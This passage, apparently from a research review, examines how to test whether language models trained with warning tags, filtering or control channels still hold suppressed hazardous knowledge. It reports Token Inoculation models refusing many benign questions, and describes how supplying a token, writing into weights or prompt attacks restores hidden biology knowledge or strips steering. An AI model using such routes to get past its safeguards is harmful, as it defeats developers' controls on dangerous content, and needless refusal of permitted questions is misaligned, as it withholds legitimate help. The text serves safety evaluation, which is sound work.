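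Better evidence of retention comes from the same discussion, where the researchers report that the tagged models tended to write toxic text when given the "bad" token. They give no figures and say they hadn't systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tokens. Because toxicity is a manner of writing, even full figures wouldn't show how many flagged facts the models could recall. The experiment on personal details came closer to measuring recall, but it counted strings that looked like personal details without checking whether they matched real entries in the training data.

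### A warning token combined with other safety data

Maini and colleagues worked with models of 1.7 billion parameters and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Right after pretraining, the models couldn't yet follow instructions, so they were tested on unfinished harmful passages instead. The unfiltered model continued 44% of these passages, and the model with all the safety measures continued 11%.

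They then trained the models to follow instructions, using data that included refusals. After this stage none of the models complied often, so a test of default behavior barely distinguished them. They next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with no harmful content. Attack success for the unfiltered model nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. Its earlier low score had shown only that it was refusing, and a little unrelated training weakened the refusals.

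They used this final stage to compare different pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the lowest harm score | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten in an educational style | 33.6% |
| Plus invented conversations with refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning token and decoding that avoids it | about 8% |

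The model in the second row is the closest to a filtered model, and it did worse than the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this reasoning doesn't apply to precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents.

The row is also limited as evidence of knowledge because attack success measures compliance, and a model can comply with a request while inventing the content. For example, a filtered model asked for the dose of a drug it has never read about may confidently give a wrong number. That answer would count as a failure of the filter if graded for compliance, but as a success if graded for accuracy.

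On TriviaQA, a test of general factual recall, the unfiltered model scored 35.2% and the model trained only on the safest text scored 34.6%. The score fell further, to 33.0%, when the researchers added the rewritten text. These models apparently lost little general knowledge through strict filtering, but the test doesn't separately measure recall of facts from the flagged documents.

Only the last row of the table has a tagged model, and that model was also trained on all the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions, together with the filter, account for the drop from 38.8% to 20.0%. The warning token and the special decoding account for the remaining drop of about 12 points, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. A comparison with filtering needs a row for a model trained only on tagged, unfiltered web text, and the table has none.

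A further experiment tested when in training to introduce the tags. After math fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the warning token was in the pretraining data, and about 30% when pretraining was standard and the token appeared only in the instruction-tuning data. Maini and colleagues conclude that models need the tags from pretraining onward.

Here too the pretraining data probably differed. "Standard pretraining" appears to mean unfiltered web text, which gave an attack success rate of 38.8% without any tags. Late tagging lowered that by about 9 points, to about 30%. Early tagging lowered the rate by about 12 points, to about 8%, but it started from the 20.0% that the other safety data had already achieved. Early tagging still looks better, especially in relative terms, since it cut the rate by more than half while late tagging cut it by less than a quarter. But much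 of the gap between 8% and 30% may come from the other safety data.

### A control signal outside the text

Both designs put their tags in the same stream as the text, so the rest of the prompt can counteract them. Castillo and colleagues built their MANCELLE models with a separate control channel that the text can't alter. They split the training documents into segments and labeled each one with concepts present in it and concepts absent from it. The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. One half of the model processes the labels, and the other half uses that output as it predicts the text.

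They also joined 15% of segments to continuations from other documents. In those places the earlier text is a poor predictor of what follows, so the model benefits more from relying on the labels.

In normal use, the model itself predicts the labels for each new segment from the text so far, so its unsteered behavior still depends on the prompt. The separation matters when a developer overrides the predicted labels, which is similar to testing a tagged model with its approved tag.

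To test the override, the researchers steered the models toward a concept such as rental services while asking about something unrelated. They then added text to the prompt meant to remove the concept. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared.

The most controlled comparison is between MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters, and an ordinary model with 399 million, trained on the same data. After four kinds of attack, the MANCELLE model's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model's were at most 0.83. However, no method of steering the ordinary model had scored above 0.91 before the attacks, so both models kept a similar proportion of their original scores. The separate channel clearly made the control stronger, but this comparison doesn't show that it made the control harder to remove.

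MANCELLE-400M also did worse than the ordinary model on general tests. Its combined score was 0.154, compared with 0.221 for the ordinary model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would give about 25%, it scored 20.8% and the ordinary model scored 30.0%.

The evidence for robustness is better at 3 billion parameters. MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its concept score under an automated search for disruptive prompts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a more capable model from Alibaba that got its steering instructions in the prompt, kept 26%. Pythia, an open model of similar size that the researchers fine-tuned on the same steered conversations, is a fairer comparison, and it kept 85%. But a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed the concept in 21 of 47 cases for Pythia and 2 of 37 for MANCELLE-3B.

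This protection covers only attacks through the prompt. When the researchers wrote directly into parts of the network that normally receive fixed values for each token, MANCELLE-3B kept 28% of its concept score. Anyone with the weights can mount such an attack.

These results support the idea that a control signal can survive a contrary prompt, but they are weaker evidence about suppressing flagged content. The attacks tried to remove a concept that the developer had added, whereas a developer who suppresses medical text needs to know whether an attacker can bring it back. The researchers tested steering away from a concept, but not under attack. Reversing the concept's signal worked well, but describing in words what the model should avoid made the concept more prominent. None of the ordinary models was pretrained with tags, so the experiments also don't compare a separate channel with a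 tag in the text. The researchers didn't test whether a model still knew about a concept after being steered away from it.

### Why low output doesn't show missing knowledge

A model reliably states a fact only if it knows the fact and is disposed to state it. A model that regularly answers questions about planted facts correctly must therefore know them. A low score is ambiguous, because the model could lack either the knowledge or the disposition.

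In the earlier quendrafil example, the tagged model with the approved tag and the filtered model each give the right answer with probability 0.05. A wrong answer is equally likely from either model, so it is no evidence about which one learned the fact. Asking more questions doesn't help, because it only estimates the same 5% more precisely for both models.

Leaving out the tag and using a neutral prompt raises the tagged model's probability slightly, to 0.065. Reliably detecting the difference from 0.05 would take about 3,800 independent questions. Even then, the score wouldn't show how much the model knows. An average of 0.065 could come from a model that would get 80% of the answers right under the flagged tag, as in the example, or from one that knows 1.6% of the facts, always states them and guesses the rest.

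## Prompting with the tag and with solved examples

The easiest way to test a tagged model for latent knowledge is to ask the same question with a different prompt. The experimenter can add the tag that marked flagged text in training, or put a few solved questions before the real one. If either change raises the score on facts that the prompt doesn't contain, the first score underestimated the model's knowledge.

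### Three prompts for every model

The experimenter asks all four models the same fixed set of questions about flagged facts in three versions: with no tag, with the flagged tag, and with several solved examples but no tag. The unfiltered and filtered models never saw the tag in training, but they need the tagged version too so that the experimenter can tell whether the tag retrieved knowledge or just changed how a model responds to an odd prompt. An unfamiliar token can also disrupt a model, so the experimenter should check that adding the tag doesn't lower scores on a harmless subject.

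The questions asked without the tag need several wordings, including some that resemble the training text, because O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token worked less well with such prompts.

Each response is correct, wrong or a refusal, and the three should be counted separately. A model that always refuses and a model that always answers wrongly both have an accuracy of zero. Wrong answers are at least weak evidence that a model lacks the facts, but refusals are no evidence about what it knows.

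The number of refusals depends heavily on the question format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused when they had to pick a letter, even on questions that they usually refused to answer in their own words. They also picked the right letter about as often on those questions as on the rest. Multiple-choice scores are therefore better evidence of knowledge, while open-ended answers are better evidence of default behavior, so a full test uses both.

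### How Token Inoculation trains a model

The closest published test of prompting with and without a tag is Token Inoculation, which Lee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. They trained instruction-tuned models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B (14 billion parameters), in two stages.

The first stage continued pretraining on 15,000 documents. Of these, 5,000 were biology papers from a collection that accompanies WMDP, with the token inserted before each flagged sentence. The other 10,000 were general documents, meant to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

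The second stage fine-tuned the model on three kinds of examples:

- 7,089 ordinary conversations and general questions
- 2,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the biology papers, with the token directly before each answer
- 500 of the same questions without the token, each paired with a refusal

For those 500 questions, the model learns both to answer and to refuse, and only the token tells it which to do.

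Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three runs. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as failures. On a set of biology, virology and non-science questions from the MMLU exam, average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Four other models started between 64.6% and 75.8% on WMDP-Bio and ended between 17.4% and 30.2%.

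Lee and colleagues also trained a version with the refusals but without the 2,000 answers under the token. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy fell further, to 1.9%, but its MMLU average fell to 47.9% because it refused many harmless questions too. They trained another version with the answers under the token but left the first-stage documents unmarked. It still scored 36.9% on WMDP-Bio, so marking the documents made the suppression much stronger.

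### What the wrong answers and refusals show

For open-ended questions, Lee and colleagues retrained the model with written answers instead of letters and had a language model grade the responses. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B without the token. RMU is an unlearning method that edits a trained model's weights to suppress its knowledge of a subject.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
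|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% |
| Refusal training alone | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% |

The last three models all have low accuracy, but for different reasons. When the Token Inoculation model did answer, it was right 44% of the time (5.3 out of 12.1), about the same as the original model's 43%. This suggests that it still had the knowledge but often refused to answer. RMU answered nearly everything and was right 8% of the time, which is consistent with having lost the knowledge or no longer being able to use it.

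The 44% is only suggestive because it comes from just one-eighth of the questions, the ones the model didn't refuse. Those questions are probably the least similar to its refusal training data, and they may be easier or harder than average.

Wrong answers can still include practical details that could contribute to harm, a risk that accuracy doesn't measure. Three language models checked each response for such details. At least one of them found some in 13.8% of RMU's responses, 6.9% of Token Inoculation's, and 45.0% of the original model's.

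### Accuracy with the token supplied

The paper's most important result for latent knowledge is in an appendix. Lee and colleagues trained and tested three models in chat format and had the serving software write the token at the start of each reply.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy | Original model | Token Inoculation, no token | Token Inoculation, token supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 10.1% | 80.4% |
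| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 17.6% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 9.9% | 72.9% |

Without the token, the models refused between 78% and 86% of the questions. With it, they refused at most 2.3% and scored within three points of the original models. Judged by its default behavior, Qwen2.5-14B had lost about seven-eighths of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, but the token restored all of it. (The 17.9% reported earlier comes from plain-text prompts, so 10.1% is the right figure to set against 80.4%.)

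The tag's position matters. In training, it came directly before the answer. When it was part of the user's question instead, Qwen2.5-14B refused 88.8% of the WMDP-Bio questions and answered only 8.2% correctly. The effect was even stronger in the Llama model, which also refused 99.2% of non-science questions. This helps developers, because users can write only in their own part of the conversation. But an experimenter who puts the tag in the wrong place could mistake a tagged model for a filtered one.

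Another experiment shows why a failure under the tag is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues gave two of the open-ended models another round of refusal training, this time on prompts designed to get around refusals. Without the token, the Token Inoculation model then answered 1.3% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the model with refusal training alone answered 0.6%. With the token, the Token Inoculation model scored 43.6% and the other model scored 0.5%.

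The 43.6% matches the original model's 42.7%, so the extra refusal training hid the knowledge without removing it. The other model scored 0.5% because it had never learned to associate the token with answering. It probably still had the knowledge, since both models started from the same weights and refusal training isn't designed to erase facts. Failure under a tag is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge unless it was trained with that tag, though success does show that it has the knowledge. A filtered model will fail under the tag whatever it knows, so it needs a different test.

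### Retained knowledge and selective refusal

Lee and colleagues measure how precisely a model refuses with

refusal selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on flagged questions)

A model scores 0 if it refuses flagged and unflagged questions equally often, and 1 if it refuses only flagged ones. In the open-ended test, the Token Inoculation model refused 30.1% of MMLU virology questions and 87.9% of WMDP-Bio questions, for a score of 0.66. The model with refusal training alone refused 48.2% and 94.7%, for a score of 0.49.

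To test their argument that knowing the answers makes refusals more precise, they varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 under the token, using five levels from 30% to 100%. They kept everything else the same, including the refusals and the checkpoint from the first stage. They trained five models at each level and excluded one of the 25 runs because its refusal rates fell outside limits they had set. Runs with higher WMDP-Bio accuracy under the token tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54). The correlation was 0.68 in a second version with 15 runs and answers of several sentences.

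These correlations use the accuracy each run reached, which can vary for reasons other than the assigned share of correct answers. Correlating with the assigned share itself is a cleaner test of cause and effect. For the longer answers, that correlation was 0.52 (p = 0.045), which is weaker but still supports the argument.

The experiment may not have changed what the models knew. They all started with the same knowledge, and training some of them on wrong answers under the token may have taught them to answer wrongly there without removing the facts from their weights. Training on contradictory answers could also make refusals less precise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The result supports training a model on correct answers under the token, but it doesn't show that a model that never learned the facts would refuse less selectively.

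### Limits of the evidence from Token Inoculation

Lee and colleagues don't include a filtered model, and one wouldn't fit naturally into their setup because their models had already learned the biology during ordinary pretraining, before anyone added a token. The experiments show that a token can hide existing knowledge and bring it back. They don't show how well a model learns a fact that appears only in tagged text, which matters more to a developer choosing between tagging and filtering.

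The accuracy under the token may also include some new learning. Both stages used papers from the collection that accompanies the benchmark, and the second taught answers to 2,000 questions based on those papers. The Qwen score rose only 1.2 points over the original, so new learning probably accounts for little of the accuracy. But training could have replaced some lost knowledge without changing the total. Testing with planted facts would settle this, because the experimenter would know exactly when each model first saw them.

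The study excludes the case where someone has the model's weights. Such a person could insert the token wherever they liked, and would probably get results similar to those in the table above.

### What solved examples can add

Few-shot prompting has long been a standard way to test a model's memory. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), for instance, measured factual recall by giving models a few solved examples and then a question, with no source text. The examples can show what form the answer should take, narrow the subject and the range of plausible answers, and make a model more likely to attempt an answer.

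Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated some of these effects in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave language models 16 solved examples before each question, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and then replaced the answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of options. Scores fell by at most about 5 points, and by 1.7 points on average for multiple-choice tasks. Scores fell more when they replaced the example questions with unrelated sentences, by 3 to 16 points for most models. They also fell more when the answers were replaced with random English words, by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring, in which the model predicts the answer from the question.

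The models in these tests apparently used the examples mainly to recognize a task they could already do. A later study, *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Khan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested factual recall rather than sentence classification. Its prompts contain no question, only a list of pairs such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model has to work out that a birth year comes next. With 50 pairs, four open models gave the right answer for 61% of facts on average, compared with 45% for ordinary prompts written by people. The weights were the same in both cases, so the ordinary prompts failed to elicit about a quarter of the facts that the lists elicited.

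Much of that gain came from showing the answer format. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers, which makes format less important, the scores were 78% and 71%.

They also tested whether examples could help with facts a model had never learned. In a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years, they replaced 40 entries with invented people. Once Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, had seen enough of the list, it gave the real birth years an average probability of about 0.85. For the invented people, the probability stayed near zero. The model had picked up the task by then, but it couldn't work out an invented person's birth year from the other entries.

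False entries about real people did more harm. When the researchers changed the birth years of 40 real laureates, the model also became much less likely to give the right years for the other laureates. This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' result, but here the examples had to convey the question as well as the format. Solved examples in a knowledge test should therefore be true.

Solved examples also help some models more than others. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, instruction-tuned models gained little from solved examples, while some models without that tuning gained more than ten points. Khan and colleagues found that chat-tuned models almost always gave fewer right answers than their base models. A comparison should therefore use models that all had the same instruction tuning, or none.

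More examples don't guarantee a better test. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that without any written cues about the task, models that process audio mostly failed to infer the task from examples, even when given more of them. If every model in a comparison scores near chance, including the unfiltered one, the examples probably didn't make the task clear.

### Choosing the examples

For a tagged model, the subject of the examples matters as much as their format. By the mixture equation, text that resembles flagged text makes the flagged condition more likely. Solved examples about other flagged drugs can therefore partly substitute for a missing tag. Examples about acceptable drugs show the same format but are weaker evidence for the flagged condition.

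The experimenter can run two versions of the prompt, one with solved examples from the flagged group and one with examples from the acceptable group. If the tagged model improves only with the flagged examples, their subject probably made the difference. If it improves equally with both, the examples may have helped just by showing the format.

No example should mention a drug that appears in the test questions. The conditions in the examples should also be balanced, since a model may favor or avoid an answer it has just seen. If a model scores above chance on questions about the absent drugs, which no training document mentions, the examples are giving away answers.

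### Facts supplied in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran a test of this kind, giving their models 16 solved biology questions before each test question. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one and were especially resistant in the cloze format. The scores appear only in a plot, but the pattern is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the facts and the examples couldn't supply them.

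The result changes when the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also asked each of their 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts with and without its abstract. They report that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. They suggest that the best performance may need both stored knowledge and the text in the prompt.

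An open-book test measures reading comprehension, so a filtered model can score high even if the filter worked. A model that has never seen the word "quendrafil" can read "quendrafil treats gout" and then answer a question about it. This requires general language ability and perhaps some basic biology, both of which the filter is meant to preserve.

An experimenter can confirm this by changing the passage to state that quendrafil treats asthma. If the model then answers "asthma", the answer came from the passage. A tagged model that learned the original fact might sometimes answer "gout" instead, which would be unexpected from a filtered model.

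The open-book result matters for deployment because a filtered model connected to a search engine can use whatever it finds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who controls access could benefit from this by giving only trusted users a database of the removed material. A tag that only the developer can supply would serve a similar purpose, but the tagged model stores the material in its weights, while the filtered model has it only when someone provides it.

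### A worked comparison

Suppose an experimenter asks about 1,000 flagged drugs, with 20 possible conditions, so that a guess is right 5% of the time. All the models have had the same refusal training and refuse 40% of plain questions. When they answer, the unfiltered model is right 80% of the time, the filtered model 5%, and the tagged model 6.5%, as in the earlier quendrafil example.

The flagged tag stops the tagged model's refusals and raises its accuracy to 80%, but has no effect on the other two models. Eight solved examples about other flagged drugs cut every model's refusals to 10%. They also make the flagged condition more likely, so the tagged model is right on 55% of the questions it answers. Each table cell gives the number of correct, refused and wrong answers, in that order.

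| Prompt | Unfiltered | Tagged | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 480 / 400 / 120 | 39 / 400 / 561 | 30 / 400 / 570 |
| Flagged tag | 480 / 400 / 120 | 800 / 0 / 200 | 30 / 400 / 570 |
| Eight solved examples | 720 / 100 / 180 | 495 / 100 / 405 | 45 / 100 / 855 |

With no tag, the tagged and filtered models differ by only 9 correct answers. The solved examples add 456 correct answers for the tagged model and 15 for the filtered one.

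The filtered and unfiltered models' scores both rise by half, from 30 to 45 and from 480 to 720, but only because the models refuse less. The filtered model is right on 5% of the questions it answers in both rows, which is the guessing rate. Only the tagged model's accuracy on answered questions changes, from 6.5% to 55%. The examples don't contain the tested facts, so this improvement must come from knowledge already in the tagged model's weights.

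The examples still bring out less than the tag does. After subtracting the 5% expected from guessing, they recover 50 of the tag's 75 points, or two-thirds. An experimenter who used only solved examples would underestimate what the tagged model knows, and therefore also its behavior-knowledge gap (the share of flagged knowledge it retains minus the share it shows by default).

If the filtered model had instead been right on 12% of the questions it answered after seeing the examples, the experimenter would next check accuracy on the absent drugs. If that had risen by a similar amount, the examples were giving away answers. If it had stayed at 5%, the classifier had probably missed some flagged documents and the filtered model had learned from them.

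## Reading knowledge from internal activations

A filtered model fails under the flagged tag regardless of what it knows, so the comparison needs a test that doesn't depend on the model's output. Probes provide one by using the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text.

### Building a linear probe

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The experimenter keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small, separate classifier on these lists. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a typical recipe in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* to find out how clearly a model represents toxicity:

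1. **Collect activations.** They ran 8,960 texts through the model, each of which people had rated as toxic or not, and saved the activations at the last token.
2. **Split the texts.** They chose four-fifths at random for training and kept the rest for testing.
3. **Fit a linear classifier.** It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
4. **Test it.** They measured how often the classifier was right about the texts it hadn't seen.

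The usual linear classifier is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

p(toxic | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b.

Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 2% of texts are flagged, a probe that labels every text "unflagged" is right 98% of the time, even though it can't tell the two classes apart. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen flagged text a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

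For example, suppose a probe gives three flagged texts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unflagged texts scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The flagged text has the higher score in five of the six flagged-unflagged pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The probe that always outputs "unflagged" gives every text the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

### Topic probes and fact probes

A topic probe predicts what kind of text the model is processing, such as medical or toxic text. A fact probe predicts a particular piece of information, such as the condition that quendrafil treats. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes a fact probe that predicts one attribute of a person or thing from the activations at its name.

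Topic probes and fact probes need different information. In "the patient took quendrafil for six weeks", the words show that the subject is medical, so a topic probe can succeed if the network merely preserves that information. The sentence does not include the fact that the drug treats gout, so a fact probe can find it only if the model supplies it from its weights.

Most published comparisons of models with different pretraining data use topic probes. These probes show whether a model can recognize flagged content, which matters for refusals and steering, but they are only weak evidence about whether it knows flagged facts.

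### When safety data enters pretraining

Sam and colleagues applied topic probes to a set of models that roughly allows a comparison of tagging and filtering. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until the safety interventions began. The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The model that never received them (the "100%" setting) trained only on safe text and is the closest to a filtered model.

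The interventions included Maini and colleagues' rewritten harmful passages and refusal conversations. One series of models also had the warning token, and another did not. The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from the first, 13th and last layers to separate safe from unsafe web text.

Starting the interventions earlier made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate without the warning token. The effect was larger with the token, and the model with interventions from the start had the highest AUC. The trends were similar at all three layers, and the separation was clearest at the last one. The AUC values appear only in plots.

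The larger effect with the token follows almost directly from the training objective. A language model's output layer scores each token with a weighted sum of the final activations, so the weights for the warning token are already a linear probe. Because training raises that score on flagged text, a model that has learned to predict the token should separate safe from unsafe text at the last layer, regardless of how many flagged facts it retains.

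The TriviaQA scores look more like evidence about facts.

| Interventions start after | TriviaQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of tokens | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Never (safe text only) | 6.0% | 36.1% |

The model with interventions from the start scored about twice as high as the safe-only model. Factual knowledge lost through filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the models differed in more than their access to harmful documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had rewritten the harmful passages. It may have added facts of its own, and its prose may be easier to learn from than ordinary web text. Sam and colleagues credit the improvement in general ability to high-quality synthetic data.

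The pattern in the table also doesn't fit a simple loss of knowledge. The model with interventions after 60% of training had 240 billion tokens in which to learn from the rewritten text, yet it scored no higher than the safe-only model. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, adding rewritten text slightly lowered the TriviaQA score. To isolate the effect of the harmful documents, an experimenter would need a model trained on the original passages with tags, and another trained on safe passages rewritten by the same Llama model.

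### Toxicity in models trained with and without toxic text

Li and colleagues controlled the training data more cleanly. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%.

Each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, had its own probe. Each model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it had 384 probes. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the model trained with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, p = 0.0002). The model trained with toxic data also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

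The model trained only on C4 could recognize toxicity nearly as well as the model also trained on 4chan text, with a difference of about one point. Some of that difference may come from the amount of training data rather than its toxicity. The 4chan text was added to a fixed amount of clean data, so the model that included it trained on 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 20.1 billion for the other.

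Li and colleagues explain the improvement with a small experiment on artificial sequences. A network that must represent more features than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap. They measure the overlap of feature i with the others as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. When a feature was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped strongly with another. The overlap fell as the feature became more common. By analogy, a model that sees more toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction of its own, which makes it easier for a probe to find.

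A separate direction is also easier to change. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 selected heads to make the output less toxic. Without steering, a model with 10% toxic data scored 49.5 for toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the C4-only model scored 41.4. With weak steering, the model with toxic data scored 16.3. The C4-only model scored 19.8 with strong steering and lost more of its general language ability.

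The study also tested two forms of tagging that attach written toxicity ratings to the pretraining text. On the same prompts, these models scored 22.0 and 19.0 when asked for nontoxic text. The reported head-by-head probe comparison covers only models trained without ratings, so it doesn't show whether tagging changes how clearly a model represents toxicity.

### Filtered models that recognize medicine

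Rathi and Radford found that filtering hardly affects a model's ability to recognize a subject. They trained linear probes at every layer to classify tokens as medical or nonmedical, using about 2 million labeled tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

The same kind of filtering brought the largest models close to chance on two medical exams, and answers to open questions were often badly wrong. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media could contribute. A probe could still identify the question as medical, since recognizing the subject doesn't require knowing that botulism comes from a bacterial toxin.

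Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate words they have trained on from words they haven't. If so, the lack of medical training helps the probe, because unfamiliar words produce activations similar to one another. A high score would then be evidence that the filter worked rather than failed.

They tested this idea with a harder classification task, training probes to distinguish neurology text from infectious disease text on medRxiv, a site for medical papers. Probes on token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered model, as one would expect if the filtered models represented whether a word was medical but not which field of medicine it came from. Probes on document-filtered models did about as well as those on the unfiltered model, perhaps because many medical words remained in documents that passed the filter.

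This test used models with 61 million parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger ones. Distinguishing two branches of medicine also requires much less knowledge than recalling what a particular drug treats. But the drop shows that probing for a finer distinction can reveal a loss that a topic probe misses.

### Facts that a model stores but can't retrieve

Fact probes have their own difficulty, because a model can memorize a fact in a form that is hard to use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work.

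In the basic version, every person had one biography, and its six facts always came in the same order. After many passes over this text, the models could predict the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with questions about the other half. The models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which always came first after the name, and much lower for the other facts.

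The researchers gave a model a biography and used probes to try to read all six facts from the final layer at several points in the text. For the employer, accuracy stayed around 2%, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%.

The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name alone. It can therefore complete the original biography but can't answer a question about the employer that gives only the name.

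More varied training text fixed this. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. The probes could now read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography stated any of them. Results from a stricter probe, which was given only the person's name, closely tracked accuracy on the questions.

These probes are not quite linear, because the researchers also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input layer. This gives the probe more room to learn answers by itself. But the same kind of probe scored about 2% on one model and nearly 100% on the other, so the difference must come mainly from the models.

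The experiment shows that a fact may still be in a model's weights even when questions and name probes fail to find it. If each flagged fact appears in one document with fixed wording, a tagged model could memorize it and still look like a filtered model in both tests. This is another reason to vary the wording and order of planted facts. The experimenter should also run the probe on the original training sentences, cut off just before the answer.

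Facts may be easier to retrieve from models trained on real corpora. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people who each had five varied biographies. This raised accuracy on people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Varied text about ordinary drugs might similarly help a model retrieve facts about flagged ones.

The experiment also suggests another explanation for the TriviaQA scores. Rewriting a passage gives a model more varied statements of the same facts, so the model trained with interventions from the start may have become better at retrieving facts that the safe-only model also stored.

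### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

A correctness probe uses a model's activations to predict whether an answer is right, but it does not identify the fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such probes on the OLMo 2 family of models. Because the training data is public, they could separate questions about material in that data from questions about events after the models' release.

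On the 7-billion-parameter model, linear probes scored 80 and 83 on two sets of questions about training material, and 61 and 64 on two sets about later events. The selection of questions exaggerates this difference, which resembles what one might expect between an unfiltered and a filtered model. Ye and colleagues removed any question that one of three models got right in 11 open-ended attempts, to exclude those the models might answer from older knowledge, and they acknowledge that this favors questions the models fail. The two groups of questions also covered different subjects.

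They also report that models encode rare facts with 84% separability but express them only 54% of the time. The 30-point difference could overstate latent knowledge, because a correctness probe can score well by detecting whether a fact is familiar. If activations differ between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, the probe can predict most of the wrong answers even if the model doesn't encode the right ones. To measure how many facts a tagged model retains, the experimenter needs a probe that identifies the correct condition for each drug.

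### When the probe learns the answer itself

A fact probe can succeed on a model that never learned the facts. Suppose an experimenter writes ten sentences about each of 1,000 flagged drugs, each linked to one of 20 equally common conditions, and collects activations from a filtered model. The model was never trained on text about the drugs, but their names differ, so the activations differ too.

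Each token has 2,048 activations in this example. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit any labels for 1,000 points if the points are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). If the experimenter splits the sentences at random, nearly every drug appears in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn from the experimenter's labels, rather than from the language model, that quendrafil goes with gout, and predict gout for a new sentence about quendrafil.

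Splitting the data by drug prevents this. The probe trains on sentences about some drugs and is scored only on others. It can then succeed only if the model represents "treats gout" similarly across both sets of drugs.

Splitting a probe's training and test data by person assumes that one fact about a person doesn't reveal another. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the employer determines the city where a person works, so a probe for the city could learn which city goes with each employer despite the split. *How do language models learn facts?* avoids this problem by using independent attributes.

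### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a direct way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them.

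They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

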